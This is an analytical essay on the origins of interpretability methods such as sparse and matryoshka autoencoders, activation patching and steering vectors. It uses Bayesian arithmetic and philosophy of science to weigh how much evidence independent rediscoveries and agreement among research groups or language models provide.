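The earliest work in this lineage comes from neuroscience. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the brain's visual cortex uses sparse coding, which represents each input as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Language researchers later applied the idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, and in 2018 Subramanian and colleagues did so with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning, the general name for these techniques, to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The Anthropic team cites most of this work in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and thanks Olshausen for comments.

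The closer predecessor is *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic published in 2022. It used very small networks to show that superposition can arise in training when features are sparse. It also described three ways to deal with superposition: build networks without it, use dictionary learning to recover the features afterwards, or combine the two.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, took up dictionary learning within months. In December 2022 they posted an interim report, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which opens by citing Anthropic's results as the motive for the work. They made artificial activations out of features they had chosen themselves, with twice as many features as dimensions and only a few active at a time. Then they trained a simple sparse autoencoder on these activations and checked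 whether it found the features. For each true feature g they looked for the most similar learned feature d, and averaged over all N true features:

score = (1/N) Σ_g max_d cos(g, d).

The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide, so a score of 1 means complete recovery. The researchers were slightly surprised that the autoencoder came close to this with a suitable sparsity penalty. But when they tried it on a small language model, their diagnostic plots looked so different that they could not tell whether it had worked.

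They thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of the Anthropic study, for comments on the report. They also thanked Nabeshima, who published the matryoshka autoencoder two years later.

The following April, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023) reported more encouraging results for very small models. In June, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced the experiment on artificial data. This appears to be the replication that Bricken and colleagues credit to Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith, two members of the other 2023 team. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the replicators wrote their own, though they borrowed some code for generating the data and asked Sharkey questions. They also mentioned that Bricken had already replicated the experiment at Anthropic. So more than three months before either study came out, one team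 knew that a member of the other had tried the method.

Most of this is in the studies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues write that the interim report "motivated this work" and describe their work as "building on" it. Sharkey supervised the project and is a co-author. Bricken and colleagues trace both lines of work to *Toy Models*. They write that the interim reports "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach in response to Toy Models", and they call the Cunningham project a "parallel investigation by our colleagues". They also credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several.

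Each team also thanked members of the other for comments. Cunningham's team thanked Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic study, and the Anthropic team thanked Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Aidan Ewart.

In a later review of the interim report, Sharkey wrote that "two parallel works used the method identified in the post". The two projects were parallel in that they ran at the same time, but they had a common source and some contact, so they were not independent in either sense. Huben believes that both teams were pleasantly surprised by each other's work. That can still be true, because someone could know that Bricken had replicated an experiment on artificial data without knowing that Anthropic was preparing a large study of a language model.

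The decision to use sparse autoencoders should therefore count once. Sharkey guessed that the interim report sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months, which suggests others would soon have tried the method anyway.

The tests were more separate. Cunningham's team studied two models from the public Pythia family, mainly in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Anthropic trained its own one-layer model and studied the neurons inside that layer. Cunningham's team used one matrix to encode and decode, while Anthropic used two. One training set was more than a hundred times the size of the other. Given these differences, a bug or an unlucky setting in one project would probably not have recurred in the other.

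Their data was much less independent. Both teams studied language models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and both ran text from the Pile through those models to train their autoencoders. Anthropic's team found a feature for the abbreviated name of the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and nearly the same feature in a second model trained on the same data. They attributed this to the Pile's large share of scientific writing. If another group using the Pile reported that feature too, we would learn more about the Pile than about language models in general.

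Both teams also used an evaluation method from OpenAI. After a language model labels a feature, a language model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The feature scores well if the predictions are accurate, even if the network never uses that feature. If many unused features scored well, both teams would have had the same misleading evidence that their methods worked.

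### Matryoshka autoencoders

The two matryoshka groups have a much stronger claim to have worked without contact. In a comment on Nabeshima's post, a member of the second group wrote that they had been working on something very similar and would publish it the following week. The commenter had already confirmed in experiments on Google's Gemma-2-2B model that the method greatly reduced feature absorption. So the group had its design and some results before it read the post, and only the write-up came afterwards. The methods also differ in detail, since Nabeshima drew most of the nested dictionary sizes at random for each training batch, whereas Bussmann, Leask and Nanda fixed five sizes in advance.

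The two groups still belonged to the same small research community. Nabeshima thanked Logan Smith from Cunningham's team and Adly Templeton from Anthropic's. Bussmann and Leask worked under Nanda in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that had also supported Cunningham. They also thanked Tom White "for first planting the seed of applying Matryoshka representations to SAEs". So at least one person outside both groups had the idea, and others may have had it too.

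The groups took nearly everything they needed from two papers. Matryoshka representation learning trains a list of numbers so that its first few entries are useful on their own, and both groups named it as their inspiration (Nabeshima also cited a related paper from 2014). A 2024 paper by David Chanin and colleagues introduced the problem, feature absorption, and supplied the tests. Nabeshima adapted its toy model, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used its task about the first letters of words.

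The groups also seem to have shared a mistaken assumption. The method relies on a small dictionary learning general features cleanly when it has no room for the specific ones. A reader of Nabeshima's post tested this on artificial data with one general feature and two specific ones that occurred only alongside it. When the general feature was present, each specific feature had a 40 per cent chance of appearing, though never both at once. An autoencoder with room for only one feature learned the general feature with a weaker trace of each specific one mixed in. A single direction reconstructs these data better if it points partly towards the specific features that often accompany the general one.

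The reader expected every matryoshka autoencoder to have this problem, including the second group's, which they had not tested. The effect may be small in real language models, where specific features are probably rarer. But the case shows how two groups can make the same mistake without any contact, since each got the assumption from the idea of nesting and not from the other group.

A third matryoshka autoencoder appeared in February 2025, from a group in Warsaw. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They took the name and the inspiration from the same 2022 work, but their method is different. Leaving aside the terms that control sparsity, the December groups minimise

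Σ_m ‖h − ĥ(first m)‖²,

where ĥ(first m) is the reconstruction of the activations h from the first m features in the dictionary. Zaigrajew and colleagues minimise

Σ_k α_k ‖h − ĥ(top k)‖²,

where ĥ(top k) uses the k features that are most active on the input in question, and α_k is a weight. Under the first formula, the feature at the head of the dictionary belongs to every nested set on every input, so it has to be widely useful. Under the second, the sets change with the input, and an elephant feature can be in the smallest set whenever there is an elephant. The Warsaw group also had a different aim. They wanted a better trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, and did not set out to cure absorption.

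There were two inventions of nested dictionaries, plus a related method. Counting by name would give three inventions of the matryoshka autoencoder, or four with the December groups' later joint paper. That paper adds new tests, but it cannot count as another independent invention because it came from the same groups.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is difficult to trace because many people have dated its origin too late. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of interpretability research on language models, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report that a popular guide by Nanda attributed the technique to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on locating and editing facts in a language model. They trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and one by Geiger and colleagues.

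Suppose one group learns patching from Meng's paper and another learns it from Vig's. The second group will appear to have invented the method independently if the citation tree begins in 2022. This error is easy to make, but following a few reference lists will usually correct it. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues describe patching as a form of causal mediation analysis and cite Vig.

The two papers from 2020 are more interesting candidates for a multiple. Vig's group studied gender bias using causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure. Geiger's group drew on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more complicated one. Both theories rely on intervening on one variable and observing the others, so they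 are not wholly separate sources. But the groups came to the technique from different problems, so a shared mistake is less likely than in the matryoshka case. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not say whether either group knew of the other.

The evidence for patching also depends less on how many people invented it than the evidence for the other methods does. A single well-run experiment can show that a swap had an effect, and a second person inventing the same swap would not help rule out a dormant pathway.

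### Steering vectors

The steering vector descends from arithmetic with word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers, or vector. They popularized the example of subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman", which gives a result near "queen". Researchers had already done similar things with older kinds of word vector. Saphra and Wiegreffe see a clear influence of this work in the steering vectors that Subramani and colleagues described in 2022 and Turner and colleagues in 2023.

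Both techniques assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that adding the direction adds the concept. Two groups that develop steering vectors without having heard of each other will still share this assumption, and they probably got it from the same source, so their agreement on the design is weak evidence for it.

Some criticisms of word vectors may also apply to steering vectors. By 2016 critics had pointed out that interesting patterns among word vectors often did not predict how well the vectors worked in a larger system. Others found that word vectors cluster in one part of the space and that their arrangement depends heavily on how common the words are.

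Steering answers the first criticism better than word arithmetic did, because it acts on a running network. Subtracting one average from the other should help with the second, crowding, because it removes whatever the two sets of activations have in common. But if the two sets of requests also differed in, say, how common their words were, the vector would include that difference too. Two groups that built their sets in the same careless way could then both mistake it for refusal.

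### Two communities that seldom read each other

In all four cases, people borrowed ideas they knew about. Researchers can also rediscover ideas without knowing the earlier work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how this became common in interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, using probes, attention patterns, analyses of single neurons and causal interventions. Their main workshop began in 2018. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in work on image networks, where the approach was new. Olah wanted to distinguish it from methods that highlight the pixels most responsible for an output.

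When Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, others in the field already had similar goals and methods. Many of the people who followed them came from outside language research, and often from outside machine learning, because they were worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on forums and blogs or discussed their work in private channels, and the older community often did not know the work existed. Newcomers learned from guides whose reading lists began with work from 2021 or 2022.

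This led to complaints about rediscovery. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov welcomed a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations, but complained that it ignored about five years of work on the same topics, including direct precedents and better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite their own earlier papers as part of the older tradition, so they are describing a dispute in which they are also participants. But they took comments from Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making the field popular.

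Stephen Casper, a member of the safety community, made a similar charge in early 2023. He wrote that the community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research, and reported often hearing senior people advise newcomers to start projects and not spend much time on the literature. In a survey of interpretability that Casper co-wrote, only 4 of the 21 sections drew heavily on the safety community's work.

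Casper's most detailed example was superposition. Machine-learning researchers had been studying "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and in 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe how the vector for a word combines its several meanings. Casper complained that two sets of researchers were now working on the same problems under different names. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later listed Arora's work among the forerunners of their method, which supports part of his complaint. But they also distinguish research on disentanglement, which usually looks for as many factors as a representation has dimensions, from work based on the superposition hypothesis, which looks for more. Looking for more factors than dimensions changes the mathematical problem and calls for different techniques.

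Other examples were weaker, and readers disputed them. Casper had argued that working out a network's algorithm is much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification. One reader thought this possible but far from obvious, and said that calling it reinvention was "far too strong". Another objected to Casper's claim that detecting deception in AI systems is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. A deceptive system need not behave very differently from an honest one, so a method that looks for a sharp change might miss it. A third reader defended reinvention and reframing as valuable in themselves. Casper asked for the argument but received none.

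A claim of rediscovery can weaken when someone checks it. In one exchange, a reader had apparently suggested that academic research already covered a theory of causality popular on the forum. Another reader followed the link and could not find the theory there. The first reader then explained that the two approaches were distinct but addressed the same question. That would still be a good reason to read the academic work, but two groups with the same question may not have found the same answer.

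Reframing an old problem can suggest new experiments. For example, superposition suggested building very large dictionaries, which someone who wanted one factor per dimension would have had no reason to do. A reframed idea gains new support by passing a test that nobody had thought to run before, but it gains little by passing only the old tests under a new name.

### Whether ignorance makes a rediscovery stronger evidence

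When the worry is that the first group's results influenced the second group, researchers who have never read the earlier work provide better evidence than those who have. They cannot have copied it, and they had no reputation to defend or attack and no published number to aim for, so they had less reason to keep adjusting an experiment until it agreed with the earlier result.

People who have not read the earlier work have not read its critics either. Around 2018 and 2019, language researchers discovered that many probing studies lacked proper baselines, and that some probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of these criticisms, including the lack of a causal test, also apply to newer methods. A group that reinvents probing today will have the same weakness as the original without knowing about it.

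Two groups with no contact can still fail the standard for independence. If a useless method passes the first group's test because the test lacks a necessary control, we should expect it to pass again when a second group runs the same obvious test.

Contact between groups can even remove errors. In the interim report, Sharkey's team divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, which weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew and made good settings hard to find. Sharkey recalls that Logan Smith noticed the problem while working on the follow-up study. A group that had never seen the report could not have corrected the mistake, though it might have avoided it by luck.

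A group that knows the objections can also design a test that could confirm them. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with random directions and with the output of two older statistical techniques, the kind of comparison that critics had found missing from early probing work. A favourable result on such a test is stronger evidence than the same result from a group unaware of the objections.

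A second study is therefore stronger evidence if the group had read the criticisms of the method, and weaker if it had read the first group's results. The best second group would know every objection to the method and every control that earlier researchers had wished for, but not how the first group's experiments came out. Few rediscoveries in interpretability meet this standard, since most come from people who knew both the criticisms and the results, or neither.

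## Calculating how much agreement is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how far a set of favourable reports should change someone's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a method works divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the reports = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting these reports if the method works, divided by the probability of getting them if it fails. "Works" has to mean the same thing throughout, for instance that the method's output identifies causes of the network's behaviour.

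### Three favourable reports

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a group that tests the method reports success with probability 0.6 if the method works and 0.3 if it doesn't, so one report of success has a likelihood ratio of 2. Before hearing any reports, a reader gives the method a 30 per cent chance of working, or odds of 0.3/0.7, about 0.43. Then three groups report success.

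If the reports are independent, their probabilities multiply. The chance of three successes is 0.6³ = 0.216 if the method works and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it fails. The ratio is 8, which raises the odds to about 3.4, or a probability of 3.4 / (1 + 3.4) = 77 per cent.

But if all three groups ran the same code on the same data, the second and third reports were bound to match the first. The ratio is then 2, the same as for a single report, and the reader's belief rises to 46 per cent.

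The reader often doesn't know which of these is true. If they are equally likely, the reader should average the probabilities before taking the ratio. The chance of three successes is (0.216 + 0.6)/2 = 0.408 if the method works and (0.027 + 0.3)/2 ≈ 0.164 if it fails.

| How the three reports arose | Chance if the method works | Chance if it fails | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
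| Independently | 0.216 | 0.027 | 8 | 77% |
| From one source | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 46% |
| Even chance of either | 0.408 | 0.164 | 2.5 | 52% |

The uncertain case falls near the lower of the other two, rather than halfway between them, because three matching reports are much more likely to come from one source than from three. A reader who starts with an even chance that the groups shared a source should raise that to 82 per cent after three successes.

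Further agreement can even weaken the evidence. If ten groups all report success, the ratio in the uncertain case drops to about 2.0. Even a working method passes this test only 60 per cent of the time, so ten independent groups would almost certainly have had some failures, and unanimous success suggests that the groups were repeating one source. For the same reason, a failure may lower the reader's confidence only slightly. Two successes and one failure show that the groups weren't all repeating one source, and they leave the reader at 49 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for three successes.

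### Partly dependent reports

Most real groups are neither fully independent nor copies of each other. A common rule of thumb converts n partly dependent reports into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The formula comes from averaging measurements. If each of n measurements has variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of k independent measurements has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the formula.

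With ten reports and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. This number can never exceed 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand reports would count as fewer than 3.5 independent reports.

The formula assumes that all the reports are equally precise, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the reader wants an average. The correlation must be between the reports' errors, not between the reports themselves. The readings of two good thermometers rise and fall together over a year because both track the temperature, and that is no reason to discount either.

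For reports of success or failure, the formula is only approximate and can overstate how much agreement is worth. In the uncertain case above, where the correlation is exactly 0.5, it treats three reports as 1.5 independent ones and gives a ratio of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8, when the true ratio is 2.5. For ten reports it gives about 3.5, when the true ratio is 2.0. Nobody has measured r for interpretability groups, so the formula is more useful for showing how quickly a modest correlation reduces the value of extra reports than for calculating a precise ratio.

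### The chance that a bad method passes

The probability of success when the method doesn't work usually affects the likelihood ratio more than the probability of success when it does. Raising the second probability from 0.6 to its maximum of 1 would increase the ratio only from 2 to 3.3, while lowering the first from 0.3 to 0.03 would increase it to 20. A single report from a test that strict would raise a reader's confidence that the method works from 30 to 90 per cent, more than three independent reports from the original test would.

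Now suppose the test is so lenient that a working method passes 95 per cent of the time and a useless one 90 per cent. Three fully independent successes would raise the reader's belief from 30 to only 34 per cent. Matching the ratio of 8 in the first example would take 39 such successes.

Methods that are quick to run tend to have a high false-success probability because each group can try many settings. If a useless method has a 30 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a group that tries four settings has a 76 per cent chance of at least one pass. A working method's chance rises too, from 60 to 97 per cent, but the ratio of its chance to the useless method's falls from 2 to 1.3. The ratio falls even if the group accurately reports its one success, although it would recover somewhat if the group also reported the failures.

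Researchers who like a method's results have less reason to keep looking for faults. A sparse autoencoder, for example, produces a list of features that people can read and enjoy. Checking a feature by looking for a theme in the passages that activate it is also a lenient test. The appeal of such a method draws more groups to it. Many groups are therefore likely to agree on a method that is easy to run, appealing and leniently tested, whether or not it works.

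This is why it helps to separate the fact that groups chose a method from the fact that their tests came out well. For one group, the likelihood ratio splits into two factors:

[P(chose it | works) / P(chose it | fails)] × [P(passed | chose it, works) / P(passed | chose it, fails)].

The first factor is usually close to 1, because groups tend to choose a method for reasons that would hold whether or not it works, as the autoencoder teams of 2023 did. It can be higher if researchers have good instincts about which ideas will work, or if a group saw encouraging results in a small trial before committing to the method. In the second case, the trial counts as a test of the method.

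### Robustness and its critics

Philosophers of science have argued about the value of agreement under the name of robustness. Much of the debate goes back to the population biologist Richard Levins, who worried in 1966 that a result from a simplified model might depend on the simplifications. He suggested modelling the same problem several times, with different simplifications but a common biological assumption. If the models agree, that suggests the result doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.

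Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out William Wimsatt's probabilistic version of the idea. If each of n methods has a probability p of misleading us, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them mislead us is pⁿ. With p = 0.3 and three methods, this is 0.027, the figure for a failing method in the first row of the table. Wimsatt's calculation leaves out the other half of the ratio, the probability of agreement if the conclusion is true, but he was right that independent errors rarely coincide.

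Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models in Levins's procedure cannot be independent, because the procedure requires them to share an assumption. If that assumption produces the result, finding the result in one model makes it more likely that the next will give it too. They also complained that comparing models is a nonempirical form of confirmation, since running another model adds no observation of the world.

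Michael Weisberg argues in *Robustness Analysis* that agreement between models supports only a conditional claim: other things being equal, if the models' shared assumption holds, the result follows. Finding out whether the assumption holds in nature requires observations.

The reply works well for experiments on artificial data. When several groups build activations from known sparse features and an autoencoder recovers those features, their results support the claim that autoencoders can find such features if they exist. The results don't show that language models contain such features. Experiments on real language models do add observations, so the complaint about nonempirical confirmation doesn't apply to them. But the groups running them may still share an assumption, so the objection about independence remains.

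Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) point out in their review, *Robustness analysis*, that failed agreement can also be informative. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure that biologists called the mesosome. Schupbach recounts that biologists came to regard it as an artefact after experiments showed that its appearance depended on how they had prepared the sample. Any number of laboratories using the original preparation could have agreed that mesosomes were real.

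### When repetition beats variety

Most scientists would expect two different instruments to provide better evidence than two readings from the same one. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that this isn't always so. In their model an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability ρ, or a randomiser that gives a positive reading with probability a whatever the truth. The user doesn't know which. Two positive readings from one instrument confirm a hypothesis more than one from each of two instruments if

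(1 − a)(1 − ρ) > ½.

If ρ = 0.2, a = 0.2 and the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, one instrument gives two positive readings with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.232 when the hypothesis is true and 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032 when it is false, a ratio of about 7.3. Two separate instruments give a ratio of 0.36²/0.16² ≈ 5.1. Two positives from a single instrument are stronger evidence because a randomiser that is usually negative would rarely give two positives in a row, so the second reading is good evidence that the instrument isn't a randomiser.

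Many bad instruments don't give random answers, however. A miscalibrated scale gives the same wrong weight every time. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) therefore replaces the randomiser with an instrument that gives the same answer whatever the truth is. With the same numbers, a second reading from the same instrument adds nothing, so the ratio stays at 0.36/0.16 = 2.25. Two separate instruments still give 5.1. In Claveau's model, two fully independent sources always give stronger evidence than one source used twice.

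Both kinds of error occur in interpretability. An unusually lucky random seed is like a lucky reading from a randomiser, and rerunning the experiment with a new seed is a good way to detect it. A bug in the code or a quirk of the training text is more like a stuck instrument, because it will probably produce the same false result on every run. Repeating an experiment with many seeds therefore protects well against luck but little against bias. *The role of replication studies in theory building* (Irvine, 2021) gives a historical example of the difference. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found that air thermometers gave more consistent readings than mercury ones, but he recognised that this consistency didn't prove they measured temperature correctly.

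Claveau's reply only partly restored the case for varied evidence. Two sources can be partly independent, and Claveau's example is the OPERA and ICARUS neutrino experiments, which measured the same beam with different detectors. A fault in one detector would not have affected the other, but an error in the timing of the beam could have affected both. When Claveau allowed for degrees of independence, he found cases in which a little more independence reduced confirmation. These cases arose only when the sources were at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable, so they might seem to matter only for very poor evidence.

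In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier then found exceptions with more reliable sources. In one example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50 per cent and has two testable consequences. Each consequence has a 33 per cent chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. A single source, 75 per cent likely to be reliable, reports that one consequence holds, which raises the hypothesis's probability to 79 per cent. If the source repeats that report, the probability stays at 79 per cent. If it instead reports that the other consequence also holds, the probability falls to 67 per cent.

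The fall occurs because the positive reports make the source less credible. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences will hold only about 11 per cent of the time, so two positive reports are a reason to suspect that the source reports positive whatever the truth. The probability that it does so rises from 8 per cent to 39 per cent after the first report and 67 per cent after the second. We should suspect the same of a language model that finds a striking meaning in every feature it labels, however varied the features are.

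Some of the exceptions may come from the way Claveau measures partial independence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that this measure can produce negative probabilities. With a simpler, linear measure, the exceptions caused by partial independence disappear from Claveau's model. The example with two consequences remains an exception, because it compares only the extreme cases and doesn't use the faulty measure. Claveau and Grenier conclude that preferring varied evidence is an "exception-prone rule of thumb", which seems fair. All these authors agree that the value of a second report depends on how the source is likely to go wrong.

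### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach argues that philosophers have relied too heavily on independence. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid. In 1827 Robert Brown saw it in pollen grains from one plant, then in grains from other plants, and then in powdered minerals. The experiments shared nearly everything except the particles, so an error in one would probably have recurred in the next. They still provided excellent evidence, because each new one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones hadn't. Pollen from other plants showed that the shape of the original grains wasn't the cause, and the minerals showed that the motion didn't come from anything alive. The remaining explanation was that the liquid's molecules were moving.

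On this account, a new method adds to earlier agreement when the favoured hypothesis predicts that it will give the same result and a rival explanation predicts that it won't. The gain is larger if the rival was plausible and fitted the earlier evidence well.

Suppose two groups have found similar features in models trained on the Pile, the text collection that both 2023 autoencoder teams used. A reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the method works, a 40 per cent chance that a quirk of the Pile produced the agreement, and a 20 per cent chance of some other explanation. These figures and the predictions below are also illustrative.

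| Explanation of the earlier agreement | Belief before | Chance of success on the Pile again | Chance of success on different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works | 40% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A quirk of the Pile | 40% | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Something else | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a third group succeeds with another model trained on the Pile, belief that the method works rises to 0.36/0.82, or 44 per cent. If it succeeds with a model trained on different text, belief rises to 0.36/0.48, or 75 per cent. The third group could even use the first group's code, provided nobody seriously suspected a fault in it.

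The number of differences between two studies is a poor guide to the value of the second. Irvine makes a similar point about psychology, where some schemes count the design features that a replication changes. A replication can change every feature and still leave the experiment's causal structure much the same, while changing a single feature can test the claim in a substantially different way.

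Schupbach's account fits the Bayesian arithmetic well, because ruling out a rival explanation lowers the chance of a favourable report when the method doesn't work, and that probability matters most. But the account requires someone to think of the rival explanation. A new experiment may happen to exclude an error nobody had considered, so there is some reason to vary even the features of an experiment that seem harmless.

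Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts the account for experiments like those on Brownian motion but doubts that it covers many cases in which scientists compare models. The models may make incompatible assumptions about the same system, so at most one can be right for the right reasons. They then can't all be reliable, so that can't be why they agree. Harris compares this to a room in which only one person saw a murder, and the investigator doesn't know who. If everyone independently names the same suspect, the witness must have named that suspect too, so the agreement is strong evidence even though most of the people were guessing.

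In another of Harris's rooms, everyone has agreed to give the same answer, and either all of them saw the murder or none did. The investigator learns nothing more after hearing the first person. Interpretability methods that make incompatible assumptions about features could be like the people in either room. Agreement among five methods makes a result more credible if a reader believes that one of them is sound but can't tell which, but it is no evidence at all if the five would have given that result whatever the network had learned.

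### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on their outputs. The technique is most reliable if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported a large test of whether they do.

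Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, and 27 did. Knight and Leveson then ran those 27 on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

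Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. Instead, this happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved two or more programs. The shared faults they had examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. A competent person could easily make either mistake alone.

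Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that ordinary testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one programmer but leaves the common misconceptions. If the same is true in interpretability, groups that test their work carefully will make fewer errors, but they will share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

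The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though several of the shared faults also appeared in the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. They had originally concluded, fairly cautiously, that the technique might still be useful but that engineers should not calculate its reliability as if the versions failed independently. Even with the shared faults, joint failures affected only about one case in 800. When the programs agreed they were usually right, mainly because each one was so reliable.

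### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists often take confidence from agreement between models. Schupbach cites a rough survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles that did this. But modelling centres borrow code from one another, and a new model often starts as a modified version of an old one. For example, one version of the Australian model ACCESS uses an atmosphere component from the British Met Office. In 2023 Kuma, Bender and Jönsson traced the code history of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties.

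Counting each model as separate evidence therefore gives too much weight to the largest families. Counting families is better but still rough, since models in one family can differ in important ways and different families may share assumptions. Under the effective-number formula, even a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of every pair of models would make 167 models worth only about 12 independent ones.

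Climate models with common ancestry can still agree for good reasons. All of them rely on the conservation of energy, for instance, and a result that follows from a well-tested law is no less credible because every model includes it. Agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from shared parts that nobody has tested well, such as approximate rules for clouds too small for a model to represent directly. Interpretability groups that share code have the same reason to ask which shared parts have been tested well.

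### Language models that make the same mistakes

N-version programming used to be expensive, because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Language models now write programs cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions again. The old question of whether versions fail independently now applies to programs written by language models, and several studies have measured how often these models go wrong together.

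*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. On 160 of the questions, all 37 models were wrong. If they had picked at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23 per cent would have chosen the most popular one. Instead, the share choosing it was spread fairly evenly between 23 and 100 per cent across the questions, and on some of them every model chose the same wrong answer. A few of the 160 questions may have had errors in the official answers, in which case the models agreed because they were right.

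Better models don't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often chose the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Some of the correlation came from obvious relationships, such as one model being built on another. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on over 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using those two as judges would have been little better than using one, even though they came from different companies.

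Voting may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting didn't show which one. The 87 per cent figure measures agreement only among models that were wrong, so it can't be used as r in the formula for the effective number.

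These results are relevant to interpretability when several teams rely on the same language model or similar ones. If the teams ask it for research ideas, they may choose the same method only because the model suggested it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the method works. If they also use the model to design the test or judge the outcome, their results may share its mistakes.

Many teams, for example, label features by asking a language model to describe what activates a feature and to score the description. Suppose two such models would each accept a meaningless feature 20 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would accept it 4 per cent of the time. If the second makes the same mistake in 80 per cent of the cases where the first does, both will accept it 16 per cent of the time, so adding the second model removes only a fifth of the false acceptances. Changing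 the feature's activation and measuring the effect on the network is a better second test, provided the same language model doesn't also judge the result.

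## Deciding which kind of replication a rediscovery is

Researchers who worked on the sparse autoencoder studies of 2023 and the matryoshka autoencoders of 2024 described their agreement as replication. Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about what that word should cover, because it refers to two different activities. A direct replication repeats a study with a procedure as close to the original as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same claim with a deliberately different procedure. Two groups that converge on an interpretability method have usually done something in between, since neither was trying to copy the other or to differ from it. Which mistakes the second study could have caught depends on which of the groups' choices happened to match.

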